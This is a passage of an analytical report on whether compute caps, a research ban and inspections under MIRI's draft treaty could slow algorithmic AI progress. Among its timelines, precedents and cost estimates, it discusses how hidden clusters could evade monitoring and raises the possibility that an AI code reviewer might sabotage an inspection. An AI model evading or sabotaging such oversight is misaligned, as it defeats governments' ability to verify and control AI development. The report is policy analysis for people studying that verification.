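To find out whether size explained the difference, they trained transformers and LSTMs with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. When a new method has exponent a and an old one has exponent b, the compute advantage of switching is proportional to C^(a/b − 1), or C^0.39 in this case. Every tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold for transformers trained with about 10^15 FLOP and 29-fold at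 about 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, gives about 77-fold.

As a result, algorithms can appear to improve for years after the last invention. Developers enlarged their runs about fourfold a year, and by this estimate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 63% a year without anyone improving the transformer. The same series of models shows no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 63% a year is 47% of the 2.8-fold yearly progress that Ho and colleagues measured. That is close to the guess that half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, and it comes from a different kind of evidence.

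The 63% is an extrapolation, though. The experiments went up to about 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves by a factor of about 100,000, to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP they take as typical of notable models in 2023. There they get a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Size at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
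| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The switch to transformers and the better balance, both scale-dependent, make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller changed the total gain to anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Drawing the altered curves another way gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. A summary of the first version by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that did the work, gives the scale-dependent share as 91% for runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers.

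The estimate of the share is more reliable than the estimate of the total, because the same two changes dominate in every version of the calculation. The transformer almost certainly gained from scale. It is much less certain that most progress since 2023 has also gained from scale, because the experiments do not cover reinforcement learning or better data.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent as well, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds at a task, and small models often never do. Using many specialised "experts" inside a model, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant twofold gain, may give a sevenfold or 20-fold gain in large runs, according to two other papers. Data may work the other way, since one paper claims that filtering the training data helps small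 runs but becomes counterproductive in very large ones. If so, better data would help most in the kind of run that a compute limit still allows.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, so there is less need to ban research. Based on the first version of the Gundlach figures, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was growing. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

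The same argument counts against Plan A, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Larger runs make good inventions easier to notice. If nobody had thought of the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor would almost certainly notice.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to a world with constant compute. Forethought imagines a separate pool of useful inventions for each scale of compute, which researchers gradually use up. The pool at a new scale might be much richer or poorer than earlier ones. This uncertainty matters less for MIRI's limit than for a freeze at today's scale, since developers have been training models at 10^24 FLOP for years and have presumably found many of the best methods for runs of that size. But the leading companies mostly looked for methods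 that help their largest models, and might have missed some that work best in smaller ones.

### What researchers could still discover

AI has sometimes improved a great deal without larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But OpenAI may have needed more chips for experiments to find the methods it used, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

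DeepSeek, another popular example, trained its V3 model in 2.79 million chip-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) cites this as evidence that export controls on chips cannot stop a country from getting close to the frontier. But DeepSeek's methods work best at scale, and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took four times as much compute as MIRI would allow.

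Sanderson and colleagues also classified seven well-known advances by whether they need a lot of compute to be useful, and tested five of them on small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which lets parts of a model share memory, made the smaller model about a third less efficient but the larger one only 7% less efficient. Sparse attention, which processes each word using only some of the earlier words, made the smaller model 48% less efficient and the larger one 4% less efficient. A researcher who tried either method only on the smaller model would probably have given up on it.

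Three advances classed as independent of compute together made the smaller model 3.5 times more efficient, but the larger model only 1.8 times. Methods that work equally well at every scale should give similar gains in both models, so the difference suggests that the classification is rough. The training runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model would take about 600,000.

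Members of the same team emphasise different sides of the result. The paper stresses that language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, mostly because of the transformer, and calls the rest "small peanuts". These claims can both be true, since under a halt researchers would still find modest improvements but would have more trouble finding the rare large ones.

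Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer and fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. This is a good reply to someone who thinks algorithms can improve without much hardware. It also suggests that a sixteen-chip limit would slow algorithmic progress, since even the experiments these companies consider small use more chips than that.

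The best evidence against relying on a cap comes from within MIRI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used by Meta and DeepSeek and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the experiments in the original papers. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still take many chips.

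All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 42 minutes, and the total is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require a developer to report a training run. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the paper's models matched older translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute, so the inventors didn't need larger runs to see that they had found something important. A small group could therefore have made the invention that gained most from scale, and recognised its value, without a monitored cluster.

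Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. But his method understates how much compute research takes. The estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and most of the later tests showing that a method still worked in large models. They also leave out the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and give a minor trick the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would waste less of it and look for ideas that need little compute to test.

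The compute used to develop new methods is also rising, and grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s, far more than anyone could use unmonitored under MIRI's draft. How much this helps a halt depends on why compute use is rising. If researchers have used up the ideas that take little compute to test, a cap will become more and more effective, but if they use more chips simply because they have them, they could go back to smaller experiments.

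A halt that restricts only the size of training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress by about half. Treaty drafters who expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall 10- to 20-fold a year should therefore still plan for it to fall three- to fivefold a year after the halt begins, unless they can also restrict experiments or research.

### Distillation without a stronger teacher

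A halt would affect distillation differently from other methods. Distillation gives a developer much of the benefit of a large training run that somebody else has paid for. But the smaller model, or student, learns to give the answers its teacher would give, so copying can bring it close to the teacher but offers no obvious way to surpass it. This limit hardly matters during an AI race, because a stronger teacher appears every few months, but a halt would prohibit anyone from training a stronger teacher.

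At first, developers could still improve their models by distilling the best existing ones, which would have come from training runs hundreds of times larger than MIRI's limit. Models under the limit might take years to catch up. The gains from distillation would then end, somewhere near the level of the best models trained before the cap.

Scher's 20-fold estimate includes distilled models, so it probably overstates how quickly developers could get past that point. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models from their 2025 sixfold estimate, though the methods also differ in other ways. If sixfold is right for progress without distillation, closing a 100-fold gap would take 2.6 years instead of 1.5, before counting any slowdown from the cap.

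Copying existing models would therefore not produce the systems that MIRI mainly fears, but this does little to reassure people who worry that criminals will misuse a model as good as today's best.

The teacher's ability is not a strict limit on the student's. A developer can have a teacher attempt a hard problem a thousand times, keep only the solutions that pass a test, and train the student on those. The student may then do better than its teacher usually does. This is closer to reinforcement learning than to copying. It works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Generating so many attempts takes a lot of chips. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. If a company held an unreleased model stronger than any public one, the limit would be that model's ability.

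### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing chips

A research team that is short of chips can partly make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If AI systems could supply almost unlimited thinking, a compute cap might slow research much less than it would slow human researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with an equation that economists use for factories:

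Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking done by people and AI, and α is the weight given to compute, which Forethought sets at one half. The number ρ describes how well thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, the term containing L approaches zero as L grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed, which Forethought rounds to 30. More or smarter AI researchers could not push progress past that ceiling without more compute.

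Forethought was asking how fast AI could improve with today's chips. For a halt, the useful feature of the equation is that the ceiling falls in proportion to K:

| ρ | Ceiling with today's research compute | With a tenth of it | With a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6 times today's speed | 0.6 times | 0.06 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3 times | 0.3 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 102 times | 10 times |
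| 0 | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If ρ is −0.2, a halt that cut researchers' compute to a hundredth of its present level would keep progress below a third of its present speed, no matter how much AI labour they had. If ρ is −0.1, the same halt would allow progress ten times faster than today's.

Nobody knows which row is right. Economic studies put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from 2 to 100, but they mostly compare modest changes in the number of workers and machines and don't cover workers who become far more intelligent or think far faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best one would speed up progress sixfold. Automated researchers could also design smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on whichever approach needs the least compute.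 Forethought therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, but it still gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and computation got cheaper. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which means that labour can readily replace it. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is close enough to zero to suggest that labour can hardly replace such experiments.

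So the answer reverses when the definition of compute changes, and the data cannot show which definition is better. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed for every company and year that research used a third as much compute as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since argued that the debate needs proper experiments because its data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise.

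The second definition is less favourable to a halt than it looks. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest permitted model, lowering the limit also reduces the compute those experiments need. Suppose an experiment has to be 1% of full size. A company training models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for fifty such experiments. A group working towards a 10^24 FLOP model would need 5 × 10^23, which sixteen H100s can do in a year. A cap on training runs therefore has to come with a cap on chips, as it does in MIRI's draft. Otherwise, researchers could use the chips they no longer need for large runs to do many more small experiments.

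More recent theory has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and the compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in training and experiment compute to future work. Epoch AI adds that millions of AI researchers might also struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

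AI has begun to speed up research in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

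METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts largely because of the same report.

This doesn't show that AI labour can replace compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic's compute may still have grown. The report shows what AI assistance can do at a company with a very large supply of chips, and a halt would take much of that supply away.

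There are also signs that faster coding doesn't translate fully into faster research. Epoch AI reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. But in a discussion of Anthropic's figures started by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader considered a team that spends half its time on things other than coding. If those things are a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double the team's output. If the team spends that half of its time waiting for experiments to finish, having fewer chips makes the wait longer.

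AI systems that do research also need chips. A hidden group would have to divide its sixteen H100s between running the systems that propose ideas and the experiments that test those ideas. Running thousands of AI researchers would take a much larger cluster, which MIRI's draft would allow only at a site that inspectors monitor.

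## Whether AI research and publication can be restricted

A cap on compute would slow the search for better methods without ending it, so MIRI's draft agreement would also make much of that search illegal. Article VIII lists the research that governments would have to stop or supervise, and Article IX gives them ways to check on one another. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea," but they reluctantly propose it because they don't think a halt could last otherwise.

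### What the ban would cover

Article VIII restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It also restricts decentralized training, which links many small clusters in place of a large one, and any training method meant to get around the compute limits. The remaining restrictions cover better ways to manufacture AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. A more efficient chip draws less electricity for the same work, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find.

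A division of the Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, would sort all this work into banned research and controlled research, which could continue under supervision. The draft doesn't assign any particular method to either category.

Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, supply chips for it, or help people collaborate on it, and they would have to stop anyone in their territory from conducting it. The ban is this broad because researchers can split a project between countries. A company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would have to stop the part in its territory.

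The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, and its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks. This exemption is hard to apply because general methods also come from people who aren't trying to build general AI. The transformer came from a team working mainly on machine translation, and an inspector applying the draft in 2017 might well have classed the project as a specialised application.

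For such cases, one reader of the draft suggested banning a system if other researchers can copy it into a different field and it works well there. The transformer would have failed this test, but only after it had been invented, when its inventors also got good results using it to parse English sentences. The same reader suggested making researchers name a specific task in advance, or show by experiment that their system depends on knowledge of its field. A member of the drafting team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the article's details. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

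The words "significantly" and "dramatically" also mean that the article could miss small improvements that add up to a large one. Ten changes that each make training 25% more efficient together make it 9.3 times as efficient, and Magic's engineers described their large savings as the product of tens of changes. The drafters' commentary is stricter than the article. It calls for a ban on all research that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable, including better ways of running finished models, which the article's list doesn't mention. A ban that broad would cover the small improvements, but also a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

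Under the draft, the Technical Body would settle these cases, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Relying on case-by-case judgment is probably unavoidable, because no fixed definition could anticipate methods that nobody has invented. But the ban's scope would then depend on a committee under constant pressure from companies and universities to permit more. The committee could gradually give way without ever announcing that it had changed the rule.

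### The whitelist and its gap

Inspectors could avoid most of these arguments when they review training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. The Technical Body would keep a whitelist of approved methods, and these runs could use nothing else. An inspector would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not judge whether an unfamiliar one was dangerous. An unlisted method in a developer's code would also suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

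Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why this check is useful even against groups that inspectors can't find. A hidden group might discover a new method with a few chips, but it would need many more to exploit the method fully. If nearly all large clusters are monitored, the group can't run its method on one of them without showing inspectors the code.

The research ban still applies to runs below 10^22 FLOP, but nobody checks the methods developers use in them, so a small laboratory could break the ban unnoticed. Much of the research that matters can be done at this scale. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, and these would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study.

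A successful illegal discovery would also widen the gap. If a new method cut compute requirements a hundredfold, a run just below the Monitored Threshold would produce a model that had taken 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty began. The whitelist therefore protects best against discoveries that need large runs to show their benefits, as the transformer did, and hardly at all against methods that work well at small scale.

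Training data would be hard to check even in monitored runs. A developer could use an approved filtering technique while still choosing better text. Scher suggests limiting the share of AI-generated text in the training data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. Inspectors would also need proof that the developer had trained on the data it showed them, and the techniques for this are not ready. This is a serious weakness if better data has been the main source of recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects.

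Companies would have their own objection to the whitelist, because both American and Chinese inspectors would read their training code. The inspections could therefore spread the powerful methods they are meant to contain. Scher would prefer to have an AI system review the code and tell human inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. Both governments would then have to trust that the system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection.

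### How many people would have to stop

MIRI's main reason for thinking that governments could enforce a research ban is that few people can do the research. The estimates depend heavily on whom one counts:

| Group | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | An interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory |
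| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

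The lists for the six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, contain 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled this figure to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish comparable lists. They think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds.

The small numbers would make it harder for a government to build a large laboratory in secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that such a government would struggle to recruit top researchers without anybody noticing their absence. But Luan was talking about people he would trust with an enormous computing budget. Nobody would have such a budget under a halt, and the skill that mattered would be finding good ideas in small experiments. Many academics who have never worked on a frontier model have that skill, so the relevant number is probably closer to 70,000 than to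 150.

Most of these people would obey the law. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. If the guess is right, about five of the 5,000 company researchers would carry on, or 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees, or 10,000 of the ten million people with basic knowledge.

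The book offers no data for this figure, which refers to publishing. Authorities can easily spot a published paper, but someone who works in secret takes a much smaller risk. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms, and that some might form an underground network to share results. They also note that some people in the industry openly say AI may replace humanity, and that the threat of prison might not deter them.

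Scher, more cautiously, expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, compute requirements that had been falling 20-fold a year would fall 1.35-fold a year with a tenth of the effort, and 1.03-fold with a hundredth.

Progress would probably slow by less than that, because many researchers now duplicate each other's work. But people who work illegally can't easily share results or hire help.

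### Checking on the researchers

Article IX requires each country to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from either country, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. They could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

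Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Confidentiality agreements would not prevent them from reporting violations. Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards because these might look like paying citizens to betray their country. In his later paper, Scher is more open to rewards, and cites an American financial regulator that gives informants 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. MIRI considers whistleblower protection the easiest measure to introduce, since it requires no new technology.

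These measures would work well against well-known companies. OpenAI or DeepSeek could hardly hide a large research programme from resident auditors who read its code. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Scher's paper lists 28 measures, including advance registration of research plans and monitoring software on work computers. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

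A secret government project would be much harder to uncover. Barnett expects that states that bar inspectors from military data centres would also bar them from classified research. Rivals would then suspect a hidden programme whether or not one existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

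The MIRI draft adopts a weaker version of the idea. An inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and forbidding them to obstruct each other's surveillance. This helps them detect buildings and power lines, but satellite images can't show that a dozen people are working on algorithms.

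MIRI concedes that small groups are a problem, particularly those trying something other than deep learning. Such a group might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and an agency that tracks former AI company staff could easily overlook a neuroscientist or a mathematician. If Steven Byrnes is right that the decisive breakthrough will come from brain-like methods that need few chips, the ban would be least effective against the research that mattered most. Criminalising the work would still deprive these groups of the grants, students and conferences that most academic fields rely on to make progress.

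Scher ends his survey unsure how easy verification would be. His uncertainty seems justified for hidden projects, but the case for controlling known companies is strong. These companies now do most of the research that requires many chips, so stopping them would remove much of current progress even if the ban failed everywhere else.

### How earlier restrictions ended

Scher and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to restrict research as evidence that governments can adopt such rules. They say that a precedent doesn't prove a rule will work. The outcome of each attempt is a better guide to whether such rules work.

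The most sweeping restriction is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. This "born secret" doctrine dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and is still law. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources. A judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information from somebody else, and the magazine ran its article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

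The government lost control of the information, but the leak did little to help anyone build a bomb, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium. AI similarly requires chips, but a better algorithm reduces the number needed, while a leaked bomb design doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium needed in the same way.

Cryptography is a closer parallel, since it also consists of mathematics and software. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and used export controls to restrict its spread. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for years but closed the case in 1996 without charging him. That year a federal judge ruled that an encryption program's source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government moved most encryption off the munitions list.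 It lifted most of the remaining controls in 2000.

Banks and online shops needed encryption, so controls on it had powerful opponents, and the harm from letting it spread was modest. A government that believed new algorithms could kill everyone would presumably fight harder to restrict them. But the history of encryption controls shows how quickly one person can make a software control irrelevant, and it suggests that an American ban on publishing algorithms would face a serious constitutional challenge. A treaty wouldn't remove that obstacle, since American courts don't let treaties override the Constitution.

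MIRI suggests beginning with restrictions on funding and publication, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes requiring an export licence to publish restricted work. Funding restrictions are on firmer legal ground, because a government can generally stop paying for research. Limits on experiments would probably also survive a court challenge more easily than limits on papers, since running a thousand chips is harder to describe as speech. If a court struck down a ban's publication rules, the ban could still keep much of its effect on companies.

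Since 1951, a US law has let government agencies issue patent secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose or even use inventions that threaten national security. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. The system works partly because inventors describe their inventions to the government when they apply for patents. AI researchers seldom need a patent to profit from a better training method, so a similar rule would miss most of them unless they had to register their work.

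Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. In 1974 many biologists paused work on a new technique for combining DNA from different organisms. The next year, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the technique. They ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, but the meeting's main result was to let most of the research resume under safety rules. Regulators relaxed those rules within a few years, once the risks looked smaller than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause while scientists work out precautions, but not for a ban lasting decades.

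After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave them grants for peaceful research. Tens of thousands took part, and the programme ran in Russia until the government withdrew in 2015. MIRI thinks something similar could keep AI researchers away from forbidden work. Paying 5,000 people a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford. But the Soviet scientists were desperate, whereas many AI researchers are already rich and some regard their work as a mission.

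### Secrecy that already exists

Companies and governments have begun to restrict the spread of AI methods for their own reasons. The leading American companies publish far less about how they train models than they did before 2020. Anthropic said it had redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research in October 2026 because the material could help other developers move faster. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February risk report also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey.

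China is also considering restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks, under way since June 2026, about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

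This exemption shows how far current policy is from MIRI's proposal. China's draft would control what leaves the country but would not restrict research within it. Anthropic's redactions likewise protect its lead over competitors without slowing its own work. MIRI's proposal requires the research itself to stop, even when the results are never shared.

Existing secrecy would still help a halt, because if only a few companies know the best methods, an outlaw group has to start from older, published ones. Scher thinks the open-source community may be several months behind, and he includes protecting unpublished algorithms and data among his 28 measures. He doubts the secrecy would last, because algorithmic secrets are often small enough for an employee to remember.

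But secrecy would make the whitelist harder to administer. If an inspector finds an unfamiliar method in a company's code a year after the treaty begins, the company might have invented it illegally or used it in secret since before the treaty. To tell the difference, inspectors would need a record of every company's methods on the day the treaty took effect. Companies that now withhold evidence from METR would have to disclose those methods to an international body.

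The draft doesn't try to suppress what people already know. Its compute limits are meant to be low enough to account for existing methods, and its research ban targets improvements that nobody has made yet. This weakens another objection from critics, that too much knowledge has already spread for a ban to work. The spread of knowledge matters mainly because it increases the number of people who could make new improvements.

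### When AI systems do the research

The measures discussed so far, including interviews, job checks, social stigma and the threat of prison, assume that the researchers are human. An AI system that can do research has no career to lose, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Scher observes that a hidden project now needs both experts and compute, but with a capable enough AI it would need only compute. It would also have far fewer employees who might report it.

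The draft lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that these can't do much of the research by themselves. Its drafters warned that if this changed, policing inference might become very expensive or even impossible. METR's finding that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests the best models can already contribute a good deal to the research, at least with human guidance and a lot of chips.

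Barnett explains that inference is much harder to control than training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The cluster could run only a few copies at a useful speed, which limits how much research they could do. A hidden group would still gain skilled assistants that wouldn't quit or reveal its work.

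Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because developers store many copies across many machines during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them are gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate research. If someone trains one anyway, he thinks inspectors would at least have to monitor that developer's inference and watch for theft of the model.

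Inspectors at monitored data centres could use automated classifiers to look for forbidden research in what users ask and what models produce. Many companies already scan for other misuse this way. Chips could also be designed to run only models on an approved list, which Scher compares to the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Like the whitelist, neither measure covers chips that inspectors haven't found.

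It would be safer never to train models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules could restrain new models, but MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep the old ones, and evaluators cannot yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability. A treaty signed after such models had spread would need to control small clusters more tightly than the draft does.

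AI could also make enforcement easier. Automated reviewers could read far more code than human inspectors, and monitoring a machine raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. This advantage is largest while most capable models run in a few large data centres. It shrinks once people can download a model that does useful research and run it on unmonitored hardware.

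## How long a halt could hold

Research restrictions could greatly slow the search for better algorithms, but hardly anyone expects them to stop every group that works in secret. How long a halt lasts therefore depends on how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, and on how small a cluster of chips inspectors can still find.

### The time a fixed limit buys

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, though someone has probably done a larger one since. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could pass 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months at half their peak speed. Starting from a run ten times larger would add only 2.1 years to the times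 below if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about nine months if they improve 20-fold.

Suppose a company finishes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using the best methods available, on the day a halt begins. MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower, and its Monitored Threshold of 10^22 is 50,000 times lower. The table gives the number of years until a run under each limit could produce an equally capable model:

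| Yearly fall in compute before the halt | Under 10^24, progress continues as before | Under 10^22, progress continues as before | Under 10^24, quarter speed | Under 10^22, quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.9 | 23 | 39 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 19 |
| 20-fold | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 11 |

Speed is measured on a logarithmic scale, so at quarter speed a 20-fold yearly fall becomes 2.1-fold. A cap on compute alone would probably slow algorithmic progress only to about half speed, so the last two columns assume that chip limits and the research ban together halve the speed again. At half speed, the 20-fold row gives 4.1 years under the Strict Threshold. If research effort fell to a tenth, as Scher thinks possible, and progress slowed in proportion, the same row would give 21 years.

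Once a dangerous capability can be trained with less than the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, the only remaining barrier is the inspectors' whitelist of approved methods. Once it can be trained with less than the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, a laboratory with sixteen H100s could train the model in about a week without having to report it, and would violate only the research ban.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Without a halt, developers could train an equally good model with less than 10^24 FLOP by around August 2027 if the compute required falls 20-fold a year from that release, or by early 2031 if it falls threefold a year.

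### Why these dates are uncertain

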